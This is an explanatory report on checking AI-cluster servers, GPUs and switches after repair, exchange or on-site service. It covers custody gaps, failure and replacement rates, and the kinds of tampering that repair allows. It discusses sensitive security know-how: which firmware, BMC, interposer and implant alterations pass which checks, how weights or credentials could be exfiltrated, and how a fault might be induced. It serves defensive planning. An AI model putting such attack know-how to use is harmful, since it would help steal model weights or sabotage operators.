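# Re-verifying servers, GPUs and switches after repair, replacement or field service

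## How servers, GPUs and switches leave and re-enter an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of computers that train or run AI models together. The biggest contain 100,000 or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and at that size something breaks every day. The operator sends some broken parts away for repair, exchanges others for replacements, and lets outside technicians open machines on site. Re-verification means checking this hardware before it goes back into service.

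Machines need re-verification because operators usually test them thoroughly only once, on arrival, and the result applies only to the machine as it was that day. Anyone who has worked on it since could have changed a chip, a cable or the software stored inside it. The machine may then go back to handling model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. These weights are often the asset most worth stealing from a cluster.

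A "returned unit" is any machine or part that enters service after a period outside the operator's control, including a replacement the operator has not owned before. "Custody" means continuous, documented control over who can touch a piece of hardware.

### What the machines contain

The eight-GPU server is a heavy chassis with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory, drives, network cards, fans and power supplies, plus a large baseboard that carries eight GPU modules. Each module combines a GPU with its own stacked memory (HBM). NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs, lets the eight exchange data without going through the CPUs.

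Newer Nvidia systems spread one such machine over a whole rack. Each compute tray in the GB300 NVL72 holds two Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs, according to Lenovo Press, and NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 18 of these trays per rack, for a total of 72 GPUs. Copper cabling at the back of the rack connects the trays to NVLink switch trays so that all 72 GPUs can work closely together. Coolant runs through the trays. NVIDIA's (2025) user guide for the similar DGX GB200 rack also lists power shelves and top-of-rack Ethernet switches.

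A network switch is also a computer. It has a main chip that forwards traffic between ports, along with a small CPU, storage, an operating system, fans and power supplies. A top-of-rack switch carries a rack's traffic to the rest of the cluster, while a management switch connects the controllers that staff use to administer the machines. Controlling one switch can therefore expose the traffic of many servers.

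All these parts run firmware, which is software stored in a component's own memory that runs before or beneath the operating system. Nvidia's A100 GPUs, for example, have a small system processor that runs firmware and takes over work from the driver. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,857 errors in these processors and lists firmware bugs as one possible cause. Reinstalling a server's operating system does not change the firmware.

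The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board. It stays on while the server is off, and administrators can use it to power, configure and update the server remotely. These capabilities make it very useful to both technicians and intruders.

A root of trust is the chip or circuit whose identity key and first code the other checks rely on. At power-on, it checks or fingerprints the next piece of firmware before that piece runs, and each stage then does the same for the one after. Attestation builds on this chain: a component signs a statement identifying itself and the firmware it runs, and another machine verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with known-good values, called reference measurements. The comparison covers only what the component measures, which does not include a wire soldered onto the board.

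When hardware first arrives, the operator does acceptance testing, which means taking an inventory, checking firmware versions, and running the machine under load for hours or days so that weak parts fail early (burn-in). This testing is mostly meant to find faults, and it misses some. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that the copper backplane of the NVL72 was still unreliable after extensive burn-in. Tests after a repair are much shorter. For the DGX GB200, NVIDIA (2025) recommends a stress test after servicing that exercises the GPUs, CPU, memory and storage in about 20 minutes. An implant (hardware or firmware added to give an outsider access, copy data or cause faults) that stays idle would not change any of these results, so a pass shows only that the machine works. To check anything more, the operator needs a baseline record made at acceptance,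 with the unit's identities, firmware, photographs, weight and electrical readings.

### Four routes out and back

In depot repair, the operator gives the faulty unit to a carrier, which takes it to a vendor's or contractor's workshop, and the same unit may be shipped back. The operator does not control who handles it while it is away. Owners of NVIDIA switches, adapters and cables who have no support contract depend on this process, because the one-year warranty described in NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* provides only factory returns. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), the company may repair or replace a faulty product, so a customer may have to examine the unit that arrives to learn whether it is the original.

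In an exchange, the replacement can arrive before the faulty part leaves. RMA, return merchandise authorization, is the vendor's procedure for taking back a faulty part and sending a repaired or different one. Before it starts, the customer opens a support case, and an NVIDIA engineer troubleshoots the fault and confirms that an RMA is needed. Under the DGX terms, the replacement then ships by the next business day. If the customer doesn't hand the old part to the carrier within ten days of delivery, NVIDIA treats the replacement as sold and sends an invoice. The operator can therefore hold both parts for a few days. The vendor and a carrier handle the replacement before it is delivered and the faulty part after the operator returns it. In some jurisdictions an NVIDIA agent runs the exchange, which adds another company to the process.

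Many Nvidia GPUs sit in servers that other companies build, and returning them takes more steps. Under Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), Nvidia helps diagnose such a GPU, but if the hardware is at fault, the customer must go through the server maker's RMA process. Nvidia's network equipment goes back to Nvidia directly.

A pool of spare parts shortens the wait for a replacement. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* include replacement within four hours from more than 50 service centers, and NVIDIA's distributors and partners also sell DGX spares that the customer stores and manages on site. A part from a service center is in other hands until delivery, whereas an on-site spare can have gone through acceptance months earlier. If the store has a lock and a log, the operator also knows who could have reached the spare since then. This advantage lasts only as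 long as the operator treats each refill as a new arrival, because the vendor's next replacement will often end up on the same shelf.

During a technician's visit, the machine stays on the operator's site, but another company's employee has it open for part of the day. Customers who want DGX support agree to give NVIDIA whatever access to their facilities it reasonably requires, as well as network access to the relevant servers. The tools NVIDIA lists for servicing DGX H100 and H200 systems include a laptop, a USB key with tools and drivers, and a second USB key with the operating system, so the visit also brings storage devices into the data hall.

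### What actually moves when one GPU fails

Server makers classify parts by who may replace them. Lenovo's *Parts list* distinguishes customer-replaceable units from field-replaceable units, which only trained service technicians may install. GPUs are usually field-replaceable units, but the amount of hardware that must be removed with a failed GPU varies considerably by design.

In an eight-GPU H100 server, the replaceable part is a single GPU with its heatsink. In Dell's procedure, the technician pulls out the tray that holds all the GPUs, undoes four screws and lifts out the failed one. Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* describes the same exchange on Lenovo's machine. Before reaching the GPU, the technician removes all the power supplies, front fans and 2.5-inch drives, then moves the entire GPU assembly onto a lift. These preparatory steps matter more for custody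 than the exchange itself, because the technician handles a large part of the server even though only one module leaves the building.

Technicians still replace single GPUs on some machines. Dell's *How to Replace Single AMD MI355X_AC GPU and heatsink in XE9785* (2026) covers this for a recent AMD model. For the older A100, Dell's instructions instead cover replacing the whole baseboard, and the new board arrives with eight GPUs already attached. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex* also covers a complete GPU assembly, and lists shipping brackets among the tools to keep on site.

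Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* cover every serviceable part of an NVL72 rack, from blank panels to the busbar. The smallest of these that contains a GPU is the compute tray, so GPUs are not replaced individually. NVLink switch trays and management switches are also removed whole. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* requires a trained technician to slide the tray out, drain the coolant, fill the tray with nitrogen and attach a tag with the time, the technician's name and the pressure reading. Someone must also remove the drives before the tray is returned. The tray then goes into a plastic bag with a Lenovo tamper label, into a carton, and onto a pallet with up to three others. When one GPU fails, three working GPUs and two CPUs are therefore sent back with it. The label is applied for the journey to Lenovo, so it can help Lenovo detect interference on that journey but does not cover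 the journey back.

NVIDIA restricts customer repairs more tightly on its own racks. On the DGX GB200, customers may replace only power supplies, power-shelf management modules and cache drives. The list for the DGX H100 and H200 is longer and includes memory, drives and a network card, but not GPUs. It also includes the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores keys and boot measurements, so a part that other checks depend on can itself arrive as a spare. In both cases, NVIDIA tells customers to use only replacements it supplies.

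Those replacements need not be new. The DGX terms let NVIDIA use "new or refurbished parts or units" at its sole discretion and decide whether to exchange one part or the full product. Dell describes the GPUs on its A100 replacement board as new, but it does so in a repair procedure, which is weak assurance of a part's history. A refurbished part may have spent a year in another customer's data center, and the new owner has no record of that year, though the vendor may.

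Under another clause in the DGX terms, support is void if the customer tampers with or removes the original hardware case while doing its own service work. An operator who plans to open returned units to inspect them should settle this with the vendor in writing before the first one arrives.

### Three cases

For re-verification, the route matters less than what the operator can compare the hardware with. This gives three cases.

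| Case | Usual route | Record available for comparison | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same unit comes back | Depot repair | The operator's own baseline record | Broken from hand-over to return |
| A different unit comes back | RMA exchange; vendor's spare-part pool | The vendor's record only | None before delivery |
| The unit never left, but someone touched it | Technician's visit | The operator's own baseline record | Partial, as good as the supervision |

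When the same unit comes back, the operator can compare it with its baseline and look for differences, such as a new serial number on a board, a changed firmware version or a few extra grams. The repair will have caused some of these, so the vendor has to explain each one. If the vendor sends a different unit, the operator has no baseline for it but can check that it matches what the vendor says it shipped. This check is weaker because the vendor's record could include an alteration made in the vendor's workshop. A machine serviced on site by a technician keeps its baseline, and an escort, a camera or a work order can narrow down what the technician could have done.

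A spare from the operator's own store does not fit neatly into any of the rows. If the operator accepted it, recorded it and kept it locked away, it has a baseline and unbroken custody, and it needs little more than a check that it still matches its record. If it was shelved unopened on delivery, it belongs with the different units, however long it has been stored.

One repair can also produce two cases. After a single-GPU swap in an eight-GPU server, the GPU module is a different unit, while the server is a machine that never left but that someone worked on. Similarly, a tray can come back from the depot in its original frame with a new GPU board inside. Each component therefore has to be classified separately, because the serial number on the chassis identifies only the chassis.

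### How often it happens

Most published figures cover failures rather than replacements. The best-known set comes from Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unplanned interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of these to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' HBM memory and 35 to network switches and cables. Scaled up to a year, the 148 GPU faults would equal about 6.1% of the number of GPUs.

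The 6.1% figure refers to job interruptions, not GPU replacements. An interruption may end with a restart, a reset or a move to another server, and the GPU that caused it may return to service the same day.

Cui and colleagues found far more critical errors than GPU replacements on Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. After merging repeated messages about the same problem, they counted 16,642 critical errors in system logs from 895 days of A100 operation and 146 days of H100 operation, 11.7 million GPU-hours in all. Over the same periods, the center replaced six GPUs: four of 448 A100s, which would no longer boot, and two of 608 H100s, which had memory errors beyond repair. That is roughly 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s per year.

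With only six events, the true H100 rate could lie anywhere between about 0.1% and 3% a year, by the usual statistics for rare events. Other clusters may well see higher rates. The count leaves out the period before Delta opened to users, when staff were replacing hardware and errors were roughly ten times as frequent. After that, the GPUs were lightly used, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and mean temperatures of 40°C or below. A company that trains large models around the clock should not plan on Delta's numbers. Still, those numbers make it hard to believe that each of Llama 3's 148 faulty GPUs was removed and sent back.

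Later data from Meta suggest that the Llama 3 figure is out of date in another way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, 78% of them from hardware. Faulty GPU compute, once the top cause, had fallen to fourth place with 50 cases (7.4%), and HBM memory led with 155 (22.9%). If each server held eight GPUs, compute faults affected about 0.8% of GPUs a year and memory faults about 2.4%, against 6.1% and 3.0% in the Llama 3 run. The categories may not match exactly, but a change of labels probably doesn't explain such a large fall in compute faults. The paper credits earlier work on specific failure modes and quick isolation of misbehaving GPUs. Isolation prevents a bad GPU from interrupting a job twice but does not keep it out of the repair queue.

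Other recent figures give only a rough idea of how often hardware fails and needs replacing. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 48 a day. In a cluster built from second-hand parts, *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that only 8 of 58 incidents (13.8%) required a new device: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM figure of 2–5% hardware failures a month, many of which needed vendor repair. If that is a share of eight-GPU servers, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have between 8 and 21 such failures a day. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) give a rule of thumb from inside Nvidia that above 10,000 GPUs, a 0.01% failure rate is a daily certainty. Taken literally as a daily rate, that is 3.7% a year, but it comes from a talk announcement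 that gives no data.

Switches fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.051% of Alibaba's top-of-rack switches in production have a critical error or crash in a month. An operator with 2,000 such switches would see about one case a month, and some of those will need only a reboot.

Failures are also concentrated in a small share of machines. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, ranked the machines in a production cluster of several thousand GPUs by their past failures, and the top 5% accounted for 64% of later failures. Some machines will therefore be repaired repeatedly, and each repair leaves the baseline record a little more out of date unless someone renews it. Replacement counts miss some of these repairs. For example, one error in the Delta logs, in which a GPU drops off the system bus, often comes from a loose connection. A technician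 can sometimes fix this by reseating the GPU, without replacing any parts.

Nvidia paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024, according to *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) in the trade newsletter Warranty Week, which compiled the figures from the company's annual and quarterly reports. Of the 2025 total, $511 million fell in the fourth quarter. A later issue of Warranty Week (2026) connected the jump with the GPUs in AI data centers. The elevenfold rise in cost does not mean that eleven times as many GPUs failed, since sales grew and Warranty Week also points to tariffs and a memory shortage that made each repair more expensive. The claims rate it reports for Nvidia rose from 0.17% in the first quarter to 0.90% in the fourth, but this is a share of sales revenue, not of units. Some of the cost of failed GPUs may also appear in the accounts of server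 makers, which handle returns for their own machines. Warranty Week (2026) reports that Dell's claims were almost flat at $897 million, while Super Micro's rose 74% to $95 million.

### A working example

None of this gives operators a replacement rate they can simply adopt. Operators of large fleets can measure their own. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta tracks its hardware-swap rate separately from its training-failure rate. Other operators have to assume a rate, and 4.5% of GPUs a year is reasonable for planning. That is several times the rate recorded on Delta and somewhat below the Llama 3 interruption rate.

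In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a replacement rate of 4.5% a year means 4,500 replacements, or about 12 a day. At Delta's rates, it would be one or two a day. If GPUs failed at the rate seen in Llama 3 training and every fault led to a replacement, it would be 17 a day. The rate will also vary over time, because new hardware fails more in its first months.

The amount of hardware affected by those 4,500 replacements depends on the machine's design. If the cluster consists of NVL72 racks and a four-GPU tray is removed each time, up to 4,500 of the cluster's 25,000 trays, or 18%, leave each year. They carry up to 18,000 GPUs, 13,500 of which had nothing wrong with them. The true numbers are a little lower because some trays will go twice. If the cluster consists of eight-GPU servers with single-GPU replacement, only 4,500 GPUs leave, but technicians open up to 4,500 of the 12,500 servers, which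 hold up to 31,500 other GPUs. With tray replacement, most of the affected units come back from outside or are new to the operator, while with single-GPU replacement, most never left but were in a server that someone worked on. Both counts include only replacements for failed GPUs, so work on drives, network cards, power supplies and switches would add to them.

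## What can be altered during a repair, and what has been documented

A technician with a server on the workbench could change it in many ways. The five classes below group these changes by which check would reveal them, because that is what matters to the person who has to check the machine afterwards. The times are rough estimates for someone who prepared in advance.

| Alteration | Access and time | What would reveal it | What it could pass |
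|---|---|---|---|
| Changed firmware | A cable or login to the powered machine; minutes | Comparing firmware fingerprints with reference measurements | Visual inspection, weighing, serial numbers |
| Changed settings or keys | An administrator login; minutes | Comparing settings and stored keys with the baseline record | Visual inspection, and often the firmware comparison |
| Substituted component | Control of the part before the repair; no extra time on site | Checking serial numbers and signed identities | Visual inspection, load tests |
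| Added component | An open machine and usually a workbench; an hour or more | Photographs, X-rays, weight and electrical readings | Serial numbers, firmware comparison |
| Interposer (a thin circuit between a component and its socket) | An open machine and a circuit made for that connector; minutes to an hour | Taking the component out and examining the connection | Serial numbers, firmware comparison, photographs of the assembled board |

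Every class can pass at least one common check, so an operator who runs only one kind of check will miss some alterations entirely.

Firmware is the easiest thing to alter. Technicians often update it during normal repairs, so an attacker may not need to open the case. The BMC is the most rewarding target because, as an analysis in Lawfare concluded, it can take over the computer entirely. Attackers have also modified firmware on network equipment, including 14 Cisco routers that the security firm Mandiant found in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India. Schneier reports this discovery in *Entries Tagged "implants"* and comments that few owners, if any, monitor routers for such changes. The 14 routers were in service, and nothing connects them with a repair.

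Settings and keys can change while the firmware stays genuine. A technician could leave an extra administrator account on the BMC, switch off the rule that blocks unsigned boot code, or add a key to the list of signers the machine trusts. Honest repairs cause similar changes, since a new mainboard may arrive with factory settings, or a technician may disable a protection for a test and forget to restore it. Most of these changes will be mistakes, but a protection left off by accident helps a later intruder as much as one disabled on purpose.

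An attacker can substitute a component without going near the operator's site. Anyone who can reach the part in a vendor's stock, at a subcontractor or on a truck can swap or modify it, and an honest technician then installs it. The attacker's gain depends on the part, since a network card handles the server's traffic and a GPU holds part of the model, while a fan offers very little. An identity check detects a part other than the one the vendor recorded, but not a genuine part that someone has modified, because its serial number and identity key still match.

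An added component is an extra chip, wire or device in otherwise original hardware. It is hard to spot because manufacturers commonly leave chip positions, and sometimes whole sections of a board, empty so that one design can serve several products. Electronic Design's *How to Hack a Server Motherboard* pointed out that someone without the circuit diagram and parts list cannot tell what should be there. Comparing the board with a photograph of it taken at acceptance avoids part of this problem.

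An interposer is a circuit placed between two genuine components that reads or changes the signals passing between them. Both components still report genuine firmware. Designing an interposer for fast connections takes skill, but academic researchers have built them for server memory. A GPU's HBM is less exposed because it sits in the same package as the chip, with no socket where an interposer could go. The connectors between a GPU module and its baseboard are easier to reach.

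### What an attacker could gain

A dishonest technician might want the data on the drives, and a thief wants the hardware. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service would be more interested in credentials, model weights or a way to damage a training run.

Credentials (passwords, access tokens and keys) are the easiest to steal because they are small. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. Copying them at full speed would take about 20 seconds through a 400-gigabit port on the cluster's network and a little over two hours through a one-gigabit management port. At one megabit a second, slow enough to have some chance of going unnoticed, it would take about three months, while ten kilobytes of credentials would take less than a tenth of a second. The weights of a large model are also spread over many GPUs, so an implant at one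 of them would have access to only a share. An implant would therefore probably be more useful for stealing credentials than for copying the weights directly. The attacker could then use the credentials to fetch the weights from wherever the operator stores them.

The stolen data still has to leave the building. It could travel over the production network, disguised as ordinary traffic, or over the management network through the BMC. *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, by the Cambridge hardware-security researcher Markettos, considers the BMC and PCI Express (the standard internal connection for cards and GPUs) as possible exits for data from one alleged server implant. Markettos thought a firewall on the BMC's traffic might stop a simple implant, but doubted that many owners of such a board would want to take that risk. An implant could also carry its own radio, which would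 have to work from inside a metal chassis in a hall full of metal racks. Or it could store the data until the next repair, when the data could leave the building with the hardware. A machine that has failed once is more likely than others to fail again.

An implant meant for sabotage does not need a way to send data out. Meta's Llama 3 training run had almost eight unplanned interruptions a day, so an implant that caused one more would be hard to distinguish from the rest. Hardware that occasionally returned a wrong result without crashing could do more harm, because the job would continue using it. Both possibilities are inferred from what the hardware does, not from a known attack.

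### Why repair suits an attacker

Tests after a repair are less thorough than acceptance tests. The staff running them are looking for the original fault, and once it is gone they have little reason to look further.

An attacker can also learn from a repair where a machine is going. Intercepting one customer's equipment requires knowing which box to take. Schneier (2015) reported in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that Cisco at one time used fake addresses to hide this. Hiding the customer is hard in depot repair, because the workshop has the unit, its serial number and usually the customer's support case, and the same unit goes back to the same owner. An exchange is harder to target. A part on a vendor's shelf could go to any customer, so an attacker who alters it there can't know who will receive it. Once an order ties the part to a customer, it may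 ship within hours, leaving little time to alter it.

The urgency of a repair helps an attacker. Idle GPUs cost money, and a manager who has paid for four-hour replacement will be reluctant to hold the part for two days of checks. A repair also provides an innocent explanation for traces of tampering that would be alarming on a new server, such as fresh marks on a screw or a new serial number on a board.

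An attacker who alters a machine before first delivery still has a large advantage, because the alteration becomes part of the baseline recorded at acceptance and later comparisons will match it. An alteration made during repair differs from the baseline. Repair is therefore the riskier time to attack an operator who keeps good baselines, but the safer time to attack one who keeps none. A factory or first shipment also gives access to many machines at once, whereas most repairs involve one.

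### Could someone cause the fault?

An attacker in the repair chain might make a target machine look faulty rather than wait for it to break, and this can be very easy. For *No Privacy in the Electronics Repair Industry*, a study of laptop repair, Ceci, Stegman and Khan (2022) disabled the audio driver on new laptops and took them to repair shops, which accepted them as ordinary jobs.

A GPU fault would have to be more convincing, because the vendor troubleshoots before replacing a GPU. Most GPU errors on the Delta supercomputer never led to a replacement. The attacker would need a fault that persists after resets, such as damaged firmware, physical damage or a steady stream of false error reports. Anyone who can produce those remotely already controls part of the machine. Sending the machine out for repair makes sense only if the attacker's existing access is not enough, for example if an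 intruder has reached the management network but not the weights, or if a data-center employee can pull a cable but can't spend an hour alone with an open server.

For an attacker, waiting for a GPU to fail is usually easier than causing a fault. At the planning rate of 4.5% of GPUs a year, an eight-GPU server has about a 30% chance of needing at least one GPU replaced within a year. If any of 100 such servers would do, the attacker can expect about three GPU replacements a month to exploit. Causing a fault makes sense only when the attacker needs one particular machine and has little time. That case is narrow, and only reasoning supports it. Still, if a machine fails soon after a security alert and the depot finds nothing wrong with it, the operator should ask why it failed.

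### Implants on the way to the customer

The best evidence for hardware tampering comes from situations similar to AI server repair. Intelligence officers have placed implants in new equipment in transit, researchers have attacked phones through replacement screens, and technicians have looked through customers' laptops. None of these cases involved an implant placed in an AI server during a repair.

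The firmest evidence is a classified US National Security Agency newsletter article, later leaked, titled *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). (SIGINT is signals intelligence.) The article, by the head of a unit that works on access to targets, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices and redirected them to a secret location. Staff there opened the packages and installed "beacon implants", which report back to the agency over the target's own network. They then repacked the devices and sent them to their original destination.

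In one operation, the devices were going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for its internet backbone. After several months a beacon called back, and the agency used it to explore the network and found that a mobile phone network used the same backbone. This let the agency collect billing records showing who called whom and where they were. The author ranked such interceptions among the unit's most productive operations.

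The author was promoting the unit's work to colleagues, so that ranking should be treated with some caution. But the photographs of the process, the named target and the account from the people who did it are strong evidence that a state will alter network equipment in transit. They are weaker evidence about repair, although a switch returning from a depot travels in the same kind of box with the same kind of carrier. It is also unclear from the article whether the beacons were added chips or changed firmware, and therefore which check would have found them.

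A much better-known but much less certain case is Bloomberg Businessweek's October 2018 report that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards sold by the US company Supermicro. *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018) summarizes the report and places the tampering during manufacturing in China, so even if the story is true, it concerns the factory and not a repair.

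The companies denied it at once and in detail. Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips and that no customer had reported any. Its statement quoted the security chief of Amazon Web Services, who wrote that Amazon had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro motherboards. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, when Apple found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in a lab and judged it accidental. Fortune (2018) reported that Bloomberg stood by its story. Two months later, Supermicro announced that an audit had found no malicious components, according to Fleishman (2018). Bloomberg published a follow-up in February 2021, which Fortune (2021) covered along with the backlash against the original. Supermicro (2021) rejected the follow-up too, and quoted the NSA as saying that it "cannot confirm"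 the incident.

Hardware specialists mostly argued about whether such an implant could work. The website Securing Hardware reported that the researchers Trammell Hudson and Hector Martin both thought the pictured position was reasonable, since a chip there could tamper with the code that the BMC loads at startup. Markettos also found the story plausible. The security firm NCC Group found too little technical detail in the report to reconstruct the attack.

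Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, agreed that the attack was plausible but did not believe it had happened. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared. That is a good argument against a mass operation, but not against one limited to a few machines. The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, but their denials were specific, and US and British government security agencies supported them. Bloomberg never produced a chip for outsiders to examine. Its reports are therefore weak evidence that such an attack took place, though the specialists' comments are fair evidence that one is possible.

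The alleged implant was supposedly discovered through unusual network traffic, but Electronic Design noted that a more sophisticated one could delay its communication until much later. The Syrian beacon took months to call back, for whatever reason. If an operator quarantines a returned unit by testing it apart from production networks, a few days without suspicious traffic therefore give little assurance that the unit is clean.

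### Malicious parts and curious technicians

The NSA needed its own staff to open the boxes, but *Shattered Trust* (Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Ben-Gurion University, tests an attack in which an honest technician installs a malicious replacement touchscreen in a phone. The paper assumes that the rest of the phone's hardware and software is genuine.

Their main device was a newly factory-reset Huawei Nexus 6P phone with standard firmware. They connected a cheap, widely available microcontroller to the line between the touchscreen's controller and the phone, so it could read touches, generate new ones and send false data to the phone's software. The paper describes the setup as low-cost but gives no price.

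Using only fake touches, the rigged screen installed an app in 21 seconds, took a photograph and emailed it in 14, and recorded the owner's unlock pattern and sent it out in 16. It could also replace a web address with a fraudulent one in under a second. It could turn off the display during most of these attacks so the owner would see nothing. Taking over the phone completely took 65 seconds and also required a flaw in the touchscreen's driver, the software that lets the phone communicate with the part. Google rated that flaw critical. On a second device, an LG tablet with a different controller, the researchers caused a crash but did not complete the attack.

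This is strong evidence that a small part with a slow, narrow connection can compromise the machine around it. The team demonstrated the attack with a prototype whose chip sat outside the phone, connected by thin wires. Shwartz and colleagues argued that a factory or a skilled workshop could shrink the chip to fit inside, or put the same behaviour in the screen's own firmware and add no chip. They also noted that the attack could survive a factory reset and firmware updates, since the malicious code is in the screen and not in the phone's memory.

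The timings should not be applied to servers, but servers may share the underlying weakness, which is that the phone's software trusted the part simply because it was inside the case. Many server components have far more powerful connections than a touchscreen, including direct access to main memory. Shwartz and colleagues cite earlier research in which a GPU used this access to record what a user typed. Modern servers can restrict which memory a device may reach and can ask some components to prove their identity. These defenses help only if the operator has turned them on and the replacement part supports them.

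Ceci and colleagues at the University of Guelph in Canada studied what technicians do during a repair. In late 2021 they left laptops that needed an audio repair at 16 providers, from national chains to local shops. Hidden software on the laptops logged everything the technicians did. The repair did not require opening the owner's files, but technicians at six providers looked through them anyway, and two copied data to an external device. Three removed evidence of what they had done, and another avoided leaving any.

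Technicians snooped in six of the 12 repairs where the researchers could detect it, so six of 16 understates the problem. Two of the remaining four providers fixed the laptop while the customer waited, and at the other two, the logs were lost. One of the two with lost logs said it had run a cleanup to remove "multiple viruses", although the laptop had none. With only 12 repairs, the true rate of snooping could be anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths. In a separate part of the study, ten of 11 providers asked for the password before replacing a battery, which does not require one.

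Despite the small sample, this is good evidence about consumer repair, but it is only indirect evidence about data centers. Technicians who service AI servers work under contracts, often on camera, and a GPU tray holds no personal photos. The Guelph technicians also didn't alter any hardware. Their behaviour does show that some people with access will use more of it than the job requires, and that some will hide it. This makes missing logs hard to interpret, since an operator whose server comes back with its logs wiped may never learn whether the cause was a cover-up or a routine cleanup.

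### Who can reach AI servers on the road

Two recent developments show how many people can access AI hardware as it moves between locked buildings. Neither involves implants that steal data.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to catch illegal diversion to China. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in one 2024 case there were also small ones inside the Dell servers, according to two people in the supply chain quoted by Reuters (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, Nation Thailand, 2025). Dell said it was not aware of any such government program, and Nvidia said it does not install secret trackers in its products. It remains unclear who installed the devices, where and when (Nusca, *U.S. secretly tracked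 AI shipments*, 2025).

The account depends on anonymous sources, though several of them agree. If it is right, someone added electronics to AI servers before they reached the buyer. A tracker needs only power and a radio, so it is far simpler than an implant that reads data. One source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers, so people have found them by opening and inspecting the machines.

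Some thieves stage car crashes to stop trucks, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, citing an NBC investigation, reports that others use hacked accounts or false GPS signals, and that thieves have taken more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026. Overhaul, a firm that monitors supply-chain risk, has recorded more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment since it began counting, according to Rogelberg's *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (2026). The article also reports a theft of more than $7 million in Nvidia chips one day before their delivery to a Supermicro site. Those thieves may well have known the delivery schedule.

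These thefts are good evidence that outsiders can find and seize AI hardware in transit, but poor evidence of tampering, because a thief wants to keep the goods and a spy has to return them before anyone becomes suspicious. Tampering becomes a concern when stolen equipment is recovered. Rogelberg describes a trailer of data-center equipment worth $1 million that was reported stolen in Florida and recovered by investigators near Chicago. An operator who gets such equipment back doesn't know who opened it in the meantime. Even if the boxes look untouched, it is a returned unit with a complete break in custody.

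### How likely is it?

The main argument for treating hardware tampering as a minor threat is that remote attacks are easier and less risky. An intruder working over the internet can try thousands of targets from one desk, puts no one at physical risk and leaves no altered hardware for the victim to examine. Shwartz and colleagues, who had good reason to stress the danger of hardware attacks, acknowledged that software attacks are easier to carry out because they need no physical access and work at scale. Schneier doubted the Bloomberg story partly because there are "easier, more effective, and less obvious ways" to plant a backdoor in network equipment. Tampering during a repair requires a person in the right workshop, a prepared part for the right model and a machine that goes back to the right place. Even then, the implant has to get its data past the operator's network controls.

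The opposing argument is that whether physical tampering is worth the expense depends on the target. The NSA could already break into networks remotely, but it still sent people to open boxes because this gave it a foothold in what the newsletter called "hard target networks". An AI company that closes off remote routes makes physical ones more attractive, and the weights of a leading model could justify a large budget. Shwartz and colleagues add that a malicious replacement part brings the attacker close to the processor with little risk or effort. The shortage of public cases doesn't show that such attacks are rare, since outsiders learned about the Syrian operation through a leak from the attacker's side, and a successful implant is one the victim has not found.

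These arguments apply to different operators. For a company with weak BMC passwords or an exposed management network, remote intrusion is clearly the greater danger, and X-raying returned servers would make little sense as a first step. A developer of leading models whose networks are well defended has more reason to expect a state to try physical tampering, though probably rarely and against a few chosen machines.

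This dispute only partly determines which checks to run. Firmware and settings are worth checking after a repair whichever side is right, because remote intruders can change them too. Adding chips or interposers requires physical access to the machine, so whether to pay for X-rays and disassembly depends almost entirely on how seriously the operator takes an attacker with a state's resources.

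## Controls before hardware is sent out and while technicians are on site

An operator can make re-verification easier before a repair starts by first deciding whether the failed part should leave the site at all. If it stays, the operator doesn't have to account for where it went. Removing the drives and stored passwords from a server before it leaves exposes much less to a thief or a spy.

### Repair on site, send away, exchange or keep

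| Choice | What leaves | What arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair on site | The failed part | A replacement part and usually a technician | An outsider has the rest of the machine open |
| Depot repair | The whole unit | The same unit, partly new | The workshop has time alone with a machine whose owner it knows |
| RMA exchange | The failed part | A part with no baseline | The operator depends on the vendor's record |
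| Exchange, but the operator keeps or destroys the old part | Nothing | A part with no baseline | The same as for any exchange |

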